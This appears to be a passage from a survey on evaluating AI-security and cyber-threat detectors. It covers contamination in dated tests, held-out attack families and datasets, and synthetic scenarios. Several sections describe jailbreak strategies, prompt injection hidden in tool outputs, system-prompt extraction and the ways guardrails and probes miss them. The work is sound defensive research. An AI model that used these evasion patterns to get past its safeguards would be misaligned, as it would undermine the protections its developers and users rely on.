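Suppose the tested model's recall falls from 90% to 75%, while the reference detector's falls from 70% to 60%. Greater difficulty would account for about 10 points of the 15-point fall, leaving 5 for contamination. This assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both detectors' recall by the same number of points, which may not be true. The comparison also needs a large sample. With 100 threats in each group, the margin of error on the 15-point fall alone is about 10 points either way.

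### Dated tests in practice

Saul and colleagues ran the best-matched of the published tests considered here. They had Gemini 3 Pro read reports of what malware did and write rules for detecting it, then discarded every rule that flagged any of 7,006 benign programs. Rules written from 4,307 malware samples caught 94.2% of later malware in BODMAS, a dataset from 2019 and 2020. But BODMAS was public years before Gemini's training cutoff, so the model might have memorised some of the samples or their analyses.

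To test whether memorised samples produced the high score on BODMAS, the researchers collected nearly 5,000 malware samples first seen in 2026, spread as evenly as possible over 520 families. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has the same cutoff as Gemini 3 Pro, wrote new rules from 4,307 of them, and those rules caught 93.9% of the other 589. With 589 samples, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so the result is good evidence that memorisation did not produce the BODMAS score.

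The 2026 test is much weaker evidence about new kinds of malware. The rules came from other 2026 samples, and Saul and colleagues did not separate the test results by whether the rules already covered each malware family. They did make that separation on BODMAS, where a version of the system that also used Gemini for uncertain cases missed 3 to 7% of malware from known families each month, but 5 to 26% from new ones. Gemini's training data could have included information about those new families, since BODMAS predates its cutoff. The 2026 test also included no new benign programs, so it gives no false-positive rate for current software.

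The SIABench results show that comparing scores from before and after a model's cutoff can mislead when the exercises aren't matched for difficulty. GPT-4o averaged 50.6% on the network exercises in the main benchmark. Jajodia and colleagues also tested it on two groups of network investigations published after its September 2023 cutoff. It answered 25 of 68 questions correctly (36.8%) in the first group and 15 of 20 (75.0%) in the second. GPT-4o would therefore appear to have lost about 14 points after its cutoff if only the first group were used, or gained about 24 if only the second were. Memorised write-ups can't explain the gap between the two later groups. The first had two easy exercises, four of medium difficulty and one hard one, while the second had three easy ones and one with no rating.

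Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on the later exercises, just as it had on the main benchmark. Jajodia and colleagues argue from this that contamination had little influence, but the ranking would also stay the same if contamination had raised both models' earlier scores by similar amounts.

Yang and colleagues divided their tasks by whether each security flaw became public before or after a model's cutoff. They found no consistent advantage for older flaws across the stages of a simulated attack, but the differences within single stages were very consistent. When the flaws were older, all nine models were better at listing possible weaknesses, by 0.10 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and worse at producing working attack code, by 0.29 to 0.75.

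The second difference probably reflects easier tasks in the later group, since having read about a flaw should not make a model worse at exploiting it. The first difference could come from memory, but it could also come from the way the models compiled their lists, which was by searching the web. Well-catalogued flaws are easier to find that way, whether or not a model has read about them before, and the later group also included undisclosed flaws and weaknesses with no entry in the main public catalogue. In an average, the two differences would partly cancel out, making it look as if the cutoff made no difference.

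Lu and Lagaisse control for difficulty differently, by pairing functions from before and after a repair. Their dataset, VentiVul, contains 200 flaws in Linux and the Chromium browser, with 263 such pairs. The two versions are usually almost identical, so a model can't tell them apart by subject or programming style. A model gets credit for a pair only if it flags the flawed version and passes the repaired one. Flagging everything therefore scores zero, and guessing at random scores about 25%.

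Performance dropped sharply on VentiVul, and most models could not reliably detect the flaws or distinguish flawed functions from repaired ones. The failure to distinguish them is more informative than the drop, because precision tends to fall when threats become rarer. Only about 2% of the functions in VentiVul are flawed, compared with 6 to 46% in the four older datasets. The language models were tested only on VentiVul, so they have no earlier scores for comparison.

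### When the score does not drop

Zhang and colleagues showed that comparing a model's scores on material from before and after its training cutoff can miss contamination because of how the questions were written. They used the language model o4-mini to write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025, and tested eight models with cutoffs within that period. On average, the models scored 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs than on questions from earlier papers.

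They also made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the papers. This time, the three models did worse on papers from after their cutoffs, by 0.7 to 2.3 points when another model graded the answers. On abstracts from an earlier benchmark, three other models lost 3.5 to 5.3 points. The drops are small, and one disappeared under another scoring method, but the direction of the change was mostly the reverse of the earlier result when the questions stayed close to the source's wording.

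Rewording had a similar effect on LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems on which earlier researchers had found a clear drop. After Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite the problems without changing their solutions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop.

None of this establishes that the models were trained on the earlier papers. To investigate this, Zhang and colleagues used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and chose 40 papers that were definitely in it. They ranked a sample of 10,000 documents using influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. The source paper came first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the model-written ones. Training on a paper apparently helps much less when a question no longer resembles the paper's text.

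A flat score therefore doesn't show that the earlier material was new to the model. The model may have been trained on that material but failed to match it to the test questions, or the later questions may have been easier. Zhang and colleagues suggest easier questions as one explanation for the rise they found. A failure to match could have affected the SIABench comparison, because Jajodia and colleagues paraphrased the older exercises but left the later ones in their original wording.

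The score on the later threats is still useful by itself. If the dates are right and the cases couldn't have reached the model another way, it can't have memorised them. In this sense, the 93.9% recall on the 2026 malware is uncontaminated. Gemini may have memorised parts of BODMAS, but that puts only the older score in doubt.

### Two large drops

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones, one of the largest drops reported for a guardrail. Young suggests that the model had overfitted to public benchmarks or been trained on them, but acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination.

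Benign prompts also made up about 38% of the public set but 7% of the new one, which greatly affects the comparison for a guardrail that rarely flags anything. Young's figures are detailed enough to estimate the scores on harmful prompts alone, though only as a range when the results for the new set's ten benign prompts are missing.

| Guardrail | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
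|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy halved on the new set, although it caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. Its accuracy was higher on the public set mainly because that set had more benign prompts, which count as correct when the model doesn't flag them. Qwen3Guard's drop does reflect weaker detection, since it caught far fewer of the new harmful prompts.

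But the new prompts were also subtler. A typical public prompt asks for a program to hijack someone's computer. In one of the new prompts, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a company's supplier database. Of the 145 new prompts, 105 fell into five categories of such indirect requests and borderline cases, and guardrails got 77 to 97% of the prompts in each category wrong.

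The other 40 prompts make it possible to roughly separate the effects of newness and subtlety. They included direct requests for dangerous help, blunt attempts to override instructions, and the ten benign prompts. Young doesn't give a separate score for them, but the totals for nine guardrails imply an error rate of about 8%, or at most about 10% on the harmful ones. On JailbreakBench, one of the public collections, error rates ranged from 9 to 28% by category. The guardrails therefore seem to have handled blunt new prompts about as well as blunt public ones, which suggests that subtlety caused most of the drop. This evidence comes from only 30 harmful prompts. A better test would include many more, along with subtle prompts from before the guardrails' cutoffs.

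The size of the fall in accuracy between public and new prompts is a poor basis for choosing a guardrail. Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise, and ranks Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B first because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% on public prompts to 49.7% on new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B fell by 37.9 points, from 84.8% to 46.9%. It was therefore much more accurate on the public prompts, and only 2.8 points behind on the new ones, which is well within the margin of error of about 8 points.

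*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop, with one detector's F1 falling from 1.000 to 0.000, which means it caught no threats in the second test set. Even random flagging would normally catch a few, so a total failure is a reason to check whether that test set contains the kind of attack the detector was built for. A detector of instructions hidden in documents, for example, might correctly ignore a user who openly asks for help with a crime, but a test that labels the request a threat would count this as a miss. A wrongly set threshold or an input format that the detector can't read could also produce a zero. Distinguishing these explanations from a real failure to recognise new attacks would take more than the two F1 scores. It would require a second test set with new examples of the attack the detector was designed to catch, in a format it can read.

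## Holding out threat families and data sources

A developer can keep some of the labelled data out of training and test the detector on it, instead of waiting for new threats to appear. What the result means depends on which data the developer keeps out, because an unfamiliar kind of attack and an unfamiliar source of data cause different problems.

### The two procedures

*Leave-one-family-out* tests whether a detector can catch a kind of attack for which it had no examples, in a setting it otherwise knows. Zaro's experiment on network traffic worked this way. The steps are:

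1. Sort the threats into families before seeing any results.
2. Reserve some benign cases for testing.
3. Pick one family and take every instance of it, including altered copies, out of the training data. Take it out of any data that helps to choose features or set the alarm threshold as well.
4. Train a new detector on the other families and the remaining benign cases.
5. Test the detector on the missing family and the reserved benign cases, and record its recall and false-positive rate.
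6. Put the family back and repeat steps 3 to 5 for each of the others.

*Leave-one-dataset-out* tests whether a detector still works on data that someone else collected, with different formatting, subjects and labelling habits. The steps are:

1. Collect datasets from several sources and delete any case that appears in more than one.
2. Take one dataset out completely, benign cases included.
3. Train a new detector on the other datasets, and set its threshold on them too.
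4. Test the detector on the whole of the missing dataset.
5. Put the dataset back and repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the others.

One formula covers both procedures. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gives it for datasets. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be all the data, $D_i$ the part left out, and $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ a detector trained on everything else. The score for that part is

$$\text{Score}_i = \text{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\ D_i\right)$$

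where the metric can be recall, AUC or any other measure. In leave-one-dataset-out, $D_i$ is a whole dataset. In leave-one-family-out, it is one family plus the reserved benign cases. The individual scores are worth reporting alongside their average, since a good average can hide a family that the detector misses entirely.

A prompted language model has nothing to retrain, so holding out a threat family means excluding it from the prompt's examples and instructions, and from any tuning. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses a limited version of this procedure, with the other families used only to tune the threshold. At the standard setting, the two methods compared had average F1 scores between 0.45 and 0.51 on held-out families. Thresholds can also fail to carry over between datasets. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests for this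 by fixing one threshold at a low false-positive rate and applying it to the held-out dataset.

### Why a held-out family can still look familiar

Removing a threat family from the training data doesn't remove any features that all the attacks in the dataset share. Suppose a researcher simulates six kinds of attack from the same computer, while the benign traffic comes from other machines. A detector trained on five of the attacks could learn to flag that computer's address. It would then catch every instance of the sixth attack without having learned how attacks behave. A feature like this address, which predicts the label for reasons unrelated to the threat, is called a *shortcut*.

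Text datasets have similar regularities. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines a published family of jailbreaks in which the prompts all make the same request and differ mainly in the string of characters attached to the end. A detector could score well on them by recognising the request. To check for this, the paper combines the attack with 850 different requests and also tests those requests without the added string.

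Prompt datasets are often built from templates, which can inflate scores on a random test split. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy for a detector tested on a random tenth of its data, and 75.5% when most of the test attacks belonged to three types missing from training. The prompts came from shared templates, so the random test set repeated the wording of the training set. If the three missing types shared templates with the others, 75.5% may also be too high an estimate for attacks written by someone else.

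### Fomin's test with 18 datasets

Fomin measured how much a change of dataset affects probes that detect malicious prompts, using 105,000 samples from 18 public datasets. The malicious samples, 47% of the total, included jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, instructions hidden in emails, and attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password. The benign samples included ordinary questions and company emails from Enron. Fomin ran each sample through a language model and trained a logistic regression classifier on the activations at the end of the user's message.

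Researchers usually test such a probe with five-fold cross-validation. They shuffle all the samples, divide them into five parts, and test on each part after training on the other four. Every test sample is new to the probe, but the probe has trained on thousands of others from the same dataset. Fomin compared this with holding out whole datasets, using the 17 that remained after merging two with the same set-up.

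| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin puts the gaps at 8.0 to 16.5 points. Cross-validation also hid the differences between the models, since all four scored above 0.99.

Part of the fall in AUC may come from pooling scores from 17 separately trained probes, since a score of 0.4 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.4 from another. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. But accuracy also fell sharply on some individual datasets, where this problem doesn't arise. On the Llama model, accuracy on Mosscap, the main collection of password attacks, was 99.5% when the probe had trained on other Mosscap samples and 79.4% when it hadn't. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on jayavibhav, a mixed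 dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on SafeGuard, another mixed dataset.

An average is therefore a poor guide to how a probe will do on a particular new source. The Llama probe detected 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, a similar dataset. It also detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of software tools, while the probe for the smallest Qwen model detected none of those attacks.

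#### Looking for shortcuts

Fomin then trained a second classifier to identify which dataset a sample came from using its activations. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. Eleven of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognising the dataset was enough to label their samples correctly. Every Mosscap sample, for example, began with the same system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer gives a chatbot), so a probe that recognised the prompt could label all of Mosscap correctly without using anything the attacker wrote. Single-label datasets don't explain the whole gap, however. Accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable mix of both labels.

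To find individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large number of features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in a probe trained on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is missing. The feature's *coefficient retention* is the lowest ratio of the two:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

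If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe and 0.06 without one dataset, its retention is 0.03, so nearly all of its apparent value came from that dataset. A retention close to 1 means the weight hardly falls, whichever dataset is left out.

Fomin counted features with a retention of one half or less as shortcuts. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features in each probe, 14 were shortcuts for Llama (28%) and 22 for Gemma (44%). The Llama share would fall to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rise to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were much more common in malicious prompts than in benign ones, so simply checking how often each feature appears would not have identified them as shortcuts.

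A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. Mosscap supplied 10,000 samples of password attacks, and the only other dataset of such attacks had 114. Leaving Mosscap out therefore removed nearly all of a threat family as well as a source, and some of the features that lost their weight may have been real signs of password theft. Fomin explicitly does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Removing all 14 from the Llama probe only lowered the average AUC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features made up for them.

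#### Seven remedies that failed

Fomin tried seven standard ways to make the probes depend less on the dataset. The first six rows of this table are for Llama and the last is for Gemma.

| Remedy | Change in score on missing datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
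| Weight samples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight samples by the inverse square root of their dataset's size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign samples | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Delete the 22 shortcut features | +0.7 |

The most informative failure was deleting directions, which raised the score on one set of malicious emails by 21.4 points but lowered the score on InjecAgent by 34.4. Deleting 16 random directions instead made almost no difference. This suggests the activations partly mix information about the dataset with information about the attack, so removing one damages the other. Fomin considers this explanation consistent with the evidence but not proven.

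Duplicate samples probably make the gap in this study look too small. About 10.5% of the samples, all of them benign, had an exact copy in another dataset. When Fomin left out one benign dataset, copies of some of its samples stayed in the training data, which would have made those samples easier to classify.

### Removing the family and the source together

When one dataset is held out, a similar one often remains in the training data, so Fomin also held out whole categories. With both AdvBench and HarmBench held out, the Llama probe's accuracy on harmful requests was 44.6%, down from 71.1% when only one was held out at a time. For jailbreaks and hidden instructions, holding out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one point further. The probe may have had little to learn from the other datasets in those categories, or it may have learned the same things from other categories.

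Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, trained detectors on four collections of jailbreaks and tested them on five others. Classifiers based on word frequencies did as well as a fine-tuned language model on a random split, but all of these classifiers scored an F1 below 0.43 on the five new collections. Flagging everything would have scored about 0.98, since 97% of the test cases were attacks. The classifiers also confidently labelled 72% of the attacks benign, which is a serious problem for a system that sends only uncertain cases to a better model.

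The kind of threat changed along with the sources, so the new sources may not alone explain the poor results. Two of the five test collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist largely of harmful requests without the elaborate disguise of a typical jailbreak. A classifier that had learned to spot the disguise would miss them. Separating the two causes would require testing disguised prompts from a new source and undisguised ones from a familiar source.

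### Jailbreaks that use a new strategy

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, held out one jailbreak strategy at a time from the training data. Their best detector was a fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model from 2018. It missed 1.7% of jailbreaks when the training data included every strategy.

| Missing strategy | Jailbreaks missed |
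|---|---|
| Telling the model that it is a superior model | 0% |
| Invoking an administrator mode | 0% |
| Asking the model to simulate being jailbroken | 4% |
| Asking the model to play a character | 4% |
| Making an ethical appeal | 8% |

An ethical appeal gives the model a moral argument for breaking its rules. Hawkins and colleagues consider it the most distinct of the five strategies and conclude that the more distinct a strategy is, the less likely the detector is to catch it. The strategies in the top three rows of the table all belong to a group they call privilege escalation, so removing one still left two similar strategies in the training data.

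The pattern is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. People had labelled only ten ethical appeals by hand. Hawkins and colleagues trained further classifiers to label the remaining jailbreaks by strategy, but these were only just over 80% accurate, so some ethical appeals may have stayed in the training data under another label. An 8% miss rate may also amount to only a few prompts. Ethical appeals were also not very different from the other strategies, since "ethical", "ethics" and "morality" were among the most common keywords across all the jailbreaks, many of which tell the model to ignore ethics and morality.

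*From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (2021) directly measured how far each held-out family of network attacks was from the known ones. For each feature of the traffic, it used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of work needed to reshape one distribution into another. Detection was better when the held-out family's features were distributed like those of the known attacks. Publishing these distances beside the scores would help readers see whether a detector had coped with an unfamiliar attack or one that closely resembled a known attack.

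### Attacks on AI agents

A threat family can resemble the others in one description of the data and differ sharply from them in another. *Structural Representations for Cross-Attack Generalization in AI Agent Threat Detection* (Iyer, 2026) showed this with 2,500 simulated records of AI agents at work, half of them attacks. Each record listed what the user and agent wrote and which software tools the agent used. Iyer trained small neural networks on two descriptions of these records. One used 26 labels, mainly for the content of the conversation, such as an injection phrase or a refusal. The other used nine labels for the sequence of steps, such as a user's message, a tool call or an error.

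| Missing family | Content of the conversation | Sequence of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Prompt injection | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Data theft | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Tool hijacking | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Unknown or uncategorised | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| None | 0.87 | 0.93 |

With the conversational labels, the detector transferred moderately well to attacks that used only words, but not to attacks carried out through tools, where its AUC of 0.26 was much worse than guessing. With the step labels, the tool-based attacks became easy to detect, and social engineering was the hardest family.

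Iyer concludes that the security of agents depends mainly on structure, because attackers can reword a request but can't hide what the agent does. The simulation may explain some of this result. The nine labels don't record which tool the agent called or where it sent the data, so a hijacked payment and an honest one could produce the same sequence. To separate attacks from benign records, the detector must have relied on some other difference, such as the number of tool calls. If that difference came from how the simulation generated attacks, it would be a shortcut shared by every family. Iyer acknowledges that the method needs testing on real records, and that attackers could split up their tool calls or imitate benign patterns.

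The conversational labels also reflected some knowledge of the held-out families. When Iyer held out prompt injection, the list still included a label for injection phrases, which only someone who knew about prompt injection could have written. A stricter test would remove that label along with the examples.

### Two high scores

In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested AdvGuard, a detector of attempts to extract a chatbot's system prompt. They held out each of four attack families in turn. Average recall on the held-out family was 99.98%, with no false positives. Each test used about 2,000 cases, half of them benign.

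AdvGuard links each of a user's queries to the most similar earlier one, then passes the resulting network to a classifier, which receives only the arrangement and strength of the links, not the text. The four families find their queries in different ways (paraphrasing, optimisation, random mutation or a trained attacking agent), but they all send many related queries. This makes them similar in the features the classifier uses, so it is not surprising that it could catch one family after training on the other three.

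An attacker who gets the system prompt with a single question would leave no such network, and none of the four held-out families included this kind of attack. Nayan and colleagues recognise the problem. Until a group of related queries reaches 30, AdvGuard relies on checking each prompt separately, and that check alone had a recall of only 69% in another test. AdvGuard produced no false positives on the held-out families, but with about 1,000 benign cases in each test, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The benign prompts also came from the same sources as those in training. On benign conversations with many turns, the false-positive rate was 1.34 to 3.42%.

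*Semantic Multi-Agent Intrusion Detection for IoT* (Jamshidi, 2026) uses four copies of GPT-5.3 to detect attacks on internet-connected devices. One copy proposes an explanation of the traffic, another generates variations on it, a third checks them for consistency, and the last gives a verdict. Jamshidi removed each of seven attack families in turn from the training data. Recall on the missing family averaged 87.9%, ranging from 85.0% for injection attacks to 93.0% for traffic floods.

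It is hard to tell how much removing a family's examples lowered recall. Jamshidi reports two sets of recall figures for the same seven families with nothing removed, one averaging about 98.5% and the other about 90%, so the drop was somewhere between 2 and 11 points. The ranking of the families is also uncertain, since each had only 40 to 57 samples. Jamshidi reports no false-positive rate for these runs, so some of the recall could have come from flagging more traffic.

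The families were also well known, and included password attacks, scanning and traffic floods, which textbooks have described for decades. Removing the labelled examples did not remove what GPT-5.3 had learned about such attacks from its training text. The result therefore shows that the system can handle well-known attacks without local examples, which is useful to a company that has never recorded one. It is much weaker evidence of how the system would handle an attack that nobody has described.

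Prior knowledge is less of a concern for Hawkins and colleagues' detector, because BERT was several years older than the jailbreaks in the test. It is harder to rule out for Fomin's probes. AdvBench, for instance, became public in 2023, a year before Llama 3.1 was released, so the model's training text may include copies of it even though the probe's training data did not. Retraining Llama 3.1 without AdvBench would rule this out, but few evaluators could afford to.

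### Balancing known and new families

Some systems have to name a threat's family as well as detect it, and they tend to assign new threats to families they already know. Montoya Sanchez, Kotal and Piplai (2026) try to prevent this for malware in *SMETA-ZSL*. A language model turns threat reports about each family into a list of numbers, called a prototype. A second network turns a malware sample's behaviour or code into the same kind of list, and the system picks the family with the closest prototype. For a new family, the system has reports but no samples to train on. It first checks whether one known family matches the sample much better than the others. If none does, it considers only the new families.

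That check involves a trade-off. A strict check sends more samples to the new families and so misnames more of the known ones, while a lenient check does the opposite. Montoya Sanchez and colleagues therefore judge the system by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on seen families, $S$, and on unseen ones, $U$:

$$H = \frac{2SU}{S+U}$$

The harmonic mean of accuracy on seen and unseen families is calculated the same way as F1, with the two accuracies in place of precision and recall. A system that correctly classified 90% of samples from seen families and none from unseen ones would have an arithmetic mean of 45% but a harmonic mean of zero.

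| Malware dataset | Seen families | Unseen families | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-AndMal (Android) | 53.75% | 50.67% | 52.21% | 52.16% |
| BODMAS (Windows) | 66.56% | 33.50% | 50.03% | 44.57% |

The ordinary averages differ by about 2 points and the harmonic means by more than 7. On BODMAS, the system was better at naming known families but much worse at naming new ones, and only the harmonic mean reflects that imbalance strongly. Evaluators should still report both accuracies beside it, because a security team that cares mostly about new threats would weigh them differently.

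An accuracy of 33.5% on new families is less impressive than it may look, because each dataset had only four unseen families. Once the system had decided that a sample was new, a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. However, the figure measures how often the system names the right family, not how often it detects malware. If it mistakes a new family for an old one, it has still recognised the sample as malware.

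This design depends on written reports, because the system would have no prototype to match for a new family until someone published an analysis of it. Montoya Sanchez and colleagues supplemented real reports with ones written by a language model, but using only real reports for the unseen families changed the harmonic means by less than 1.5 points. The test therefore fairly imitates the days after a security company publishes its analysis of a new family, when other defenders have read about it but have no samples.

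## Building synthetic threat scenarios

Evaluators can hold out data only for attacks that someone has already recorded. To test a detector on any other attack, they have to build a test case. A *synthetic scenario* is a test case that someone simulated, generated or altered, rather than one taken directly from the records of a real incident.

Whoever builds a synthetic scenario knows every trace in it, which gives evaluators a complete answer key. After a real break-in, investigators can label only the traces they found, so any they missed count as benign. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) applies this approach to security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's alerts. It injects synthetic attacks, asks participants for details such as the attacker's address and the kind of scan they saw, and compares their answers with the known scenario.

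Building a synthetic case also protects victims' data. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chimera* that, for privacy and legal reasons, companies rarely release internal logs. They describe one dataset recorded from real people in which masking had left many emails short and incomplete. A builder can also change one factor, such as the hours an attacker works, and keep everything else the same, whereas two real incidents usually differ in many ways.

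Finally, a builder can write test cases before a threat appears. The bank whose filter missed gambling requests could have written some itself and tested the filter on them before any customer sent one. But someone would have had to think of gambling first, and every method of building scenarios has a similar limit.

| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | Highest degree of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
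| Altering a known attack | Some of its features or wording | How the attack works | Altered variant |
| Mixing two families | The share of each | The two known families | Altered variant |
| Filling in a template | Names, addresses and similar details | The plot | New instance |
| Simulating an organisation | The setting, the staff and the attack | The simulator's rules | New domain, or a new mechanism if the builder invents one |
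| Having a language model write the case | Potentially everything | The format and the instructions | New family, relative to the detector's training data |

### Altering and mixing known attacks

It is easy to change part of a recorded attack. Zaro originally planned to use altered and mixed attacks in place of new ones, and added held-out families only to check that the two behaved alike. They did not, and the difference became the subject of the study.

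The four detectors were a random forest and XGBoost (both ensembles of decision trees), a convolutional neural network and a small transformer. None was a language model. Each labelled *flows*, which are statistical summaries of network connections, and Zaro set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of benign flows.

To alter an attack, Zaro changed some of the 82 numbers that describe a flow and searched for the changes most likely to get it past the detector. Only 42 of the numbers could change, such as the sizes and timing of the packets that the attacker sends. The main comparison also limited the size of each change, so that a typical number could at most roughly double. To mix two families, Zaro took a flow from each, $x_a$ and $x_b$, and calculated a weighted average:

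$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x_a + (1-\lambda)x_b$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0.3 and 0.7. The table gives the share of attack flows that each detector caught, averaged over five runs. For altered attacks, it is the lowest share under any of the searches.

| Detector | Altered attacks | Mixed families | Held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 94.8% | 76.2% |
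| XGBoost | 99.7% | 93.4% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 90.8% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 70.6% | 22.8% |

Scores on altered attacks overestimated scores on held-out families by 24 to 72 points. The altered attacks were also little help in choosing a detector. Both tree ensembles caught 99.7% of them, but the random forest caught nearly twice as many held-out attacks as XGBoost. Mixed attacks were harder than altered ones for most detectors, but still far easier than held-out families.

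Two of the six families had very few test flows (32 and 221), but the gap was still 24 to 66 points on the other four alone, so it does not depend on how Zaro averaged the results. The gap was also 29 to 62 points when Zaro trained three of the detectors on the earliest 70% of each family and tested them on the rest, so it does not come from testing on flows recorded alongside the training flows.

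Results varied widely between attack families. All four detectors caught every flow of a distributed flood, in which many machines overwhelm a target, though none had trained on one. Zaro suggests this is probably because the training data still included floods from single machines. On password guessing, recall ranged from 57% for the random forest to zero for the convolutional network. Some results also depended heavily on which flows were in the training sample. The transformer caught 88% of held-out botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four.

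Zaro repeated the experiment on a second public dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three runs and without the transformer.

| Detector | Altered attacks | Held-out families | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| XGBoost | 99.1% | 71.0% | 28.1 |
| Convolutional network | 96.3% | 28.5% | 67.9 |

The direction was the same in every run, but the gap for XGBoost was less than half its earlier size. Much of the change came from password guessing. When that family was held out, XGBoost caught 4% of it in the first dataset and 100% in the second. A held-out score therefore depends on the dataset as well as on which family is held out.

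### Why a variant stays close to its parent

An altered flow keeps most of what made the original recognisable. In Zaro's study, 40 of the 82 numbers could not change, including those for the victim's replies, which an attacker doesn't control. The rest could change only by a limited amount. A mixed flow lies on a straight line between two known attacks, so a detector that flags both ends will often flag the middle too. A new attack family isn't constrained in these ways and may be far from the known ones.

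Changing numbers directly can also produce attacks that could never occur. Among the altered and mixed flows, 74 to 93% contained arithmetic errors, such as a bytes-per-second figure that no longer matched the total bytes and the duration. Zaro reran the alterations, recalculating these figures after each step, and the gap remained at 24 to 70 points. Recalculating does not guarantee that real packets could produce every altered flow. The rerun did not include the mixed flows, so their results are less certain.

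However, altered threats are not always easy to detect. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the guardrail LlamaGuard-8B caught 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts, but 50%, 20% and 12% when the same requests were disguised in three different ways. When Zaro relaxed the limit on the size of each change, the convolutional network's recall fell to 18.7%, although the tree ensembles stayed above 99%.

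These attacks were hard to detect, but they were not a new kind of attack. A test on altered attacks measures whether a detector can withstand evasion, which matters when attackers know about the detector.

Another way to mix two attacks is to chain their steps, which avoids impossible averages. Yu and colleagues included three combined attacks based on cases documented by the US Department of Justice. Their example is an employee who gradually gains more access and later, as an administrator, steals sensitive data. Most of the resulting records would look like normal administration. Each step is familiar, so a detector has to recognise the sequence.

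### Filling in a template

A template fixes the plot of a scenario and leaves blanks for the details. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, uses templates to test whether language models know how to carry out cyber attacks. The method also works for testing whether models can detect threats.

*What Lies Beneath the Surface* (Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne, 2024) describes the early version. A specialist in simulated attacks writes a scenario with multiple-choice questions, and software gives its variables new values for each test. According to Cyber Security News, these variables include usernames and internet addresses. This is meant to prevent models from memorising the answers and to produce many questions cheaply. One scenario, about taking over a company network, covers 46 techniques from MITRE's public catalogue of what attackers do.

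Changing the names in a question stops a model from matching it to a copy in its training text, but the question still requires the same reasoning. Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025), in *OCCULT*, report that DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 90% of these questions correctly. The changing details make it less likely that the model had memorised particular questions, but it could still have learned the techniques from the many public descriptions of them. That is acceptable in a test of knowledge but would be a problem in a test of novelty, because each filled-in copy is only a new instance of a known scenario.

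When a detail affects the correct answer, the answer key has to change with it. Another of MITRE's tests handles this by generating a random directory of a company's users, computers and permissions. BloodHound, an established tool for finding attack routes through such directories, runs a fixed set of queries on it. The language model receives the same queries in plain English, and the test compares its answers with BloodHound's results. Those results serve as the answer key for each new directory, so any mistake BloodHound makes is also in the key.

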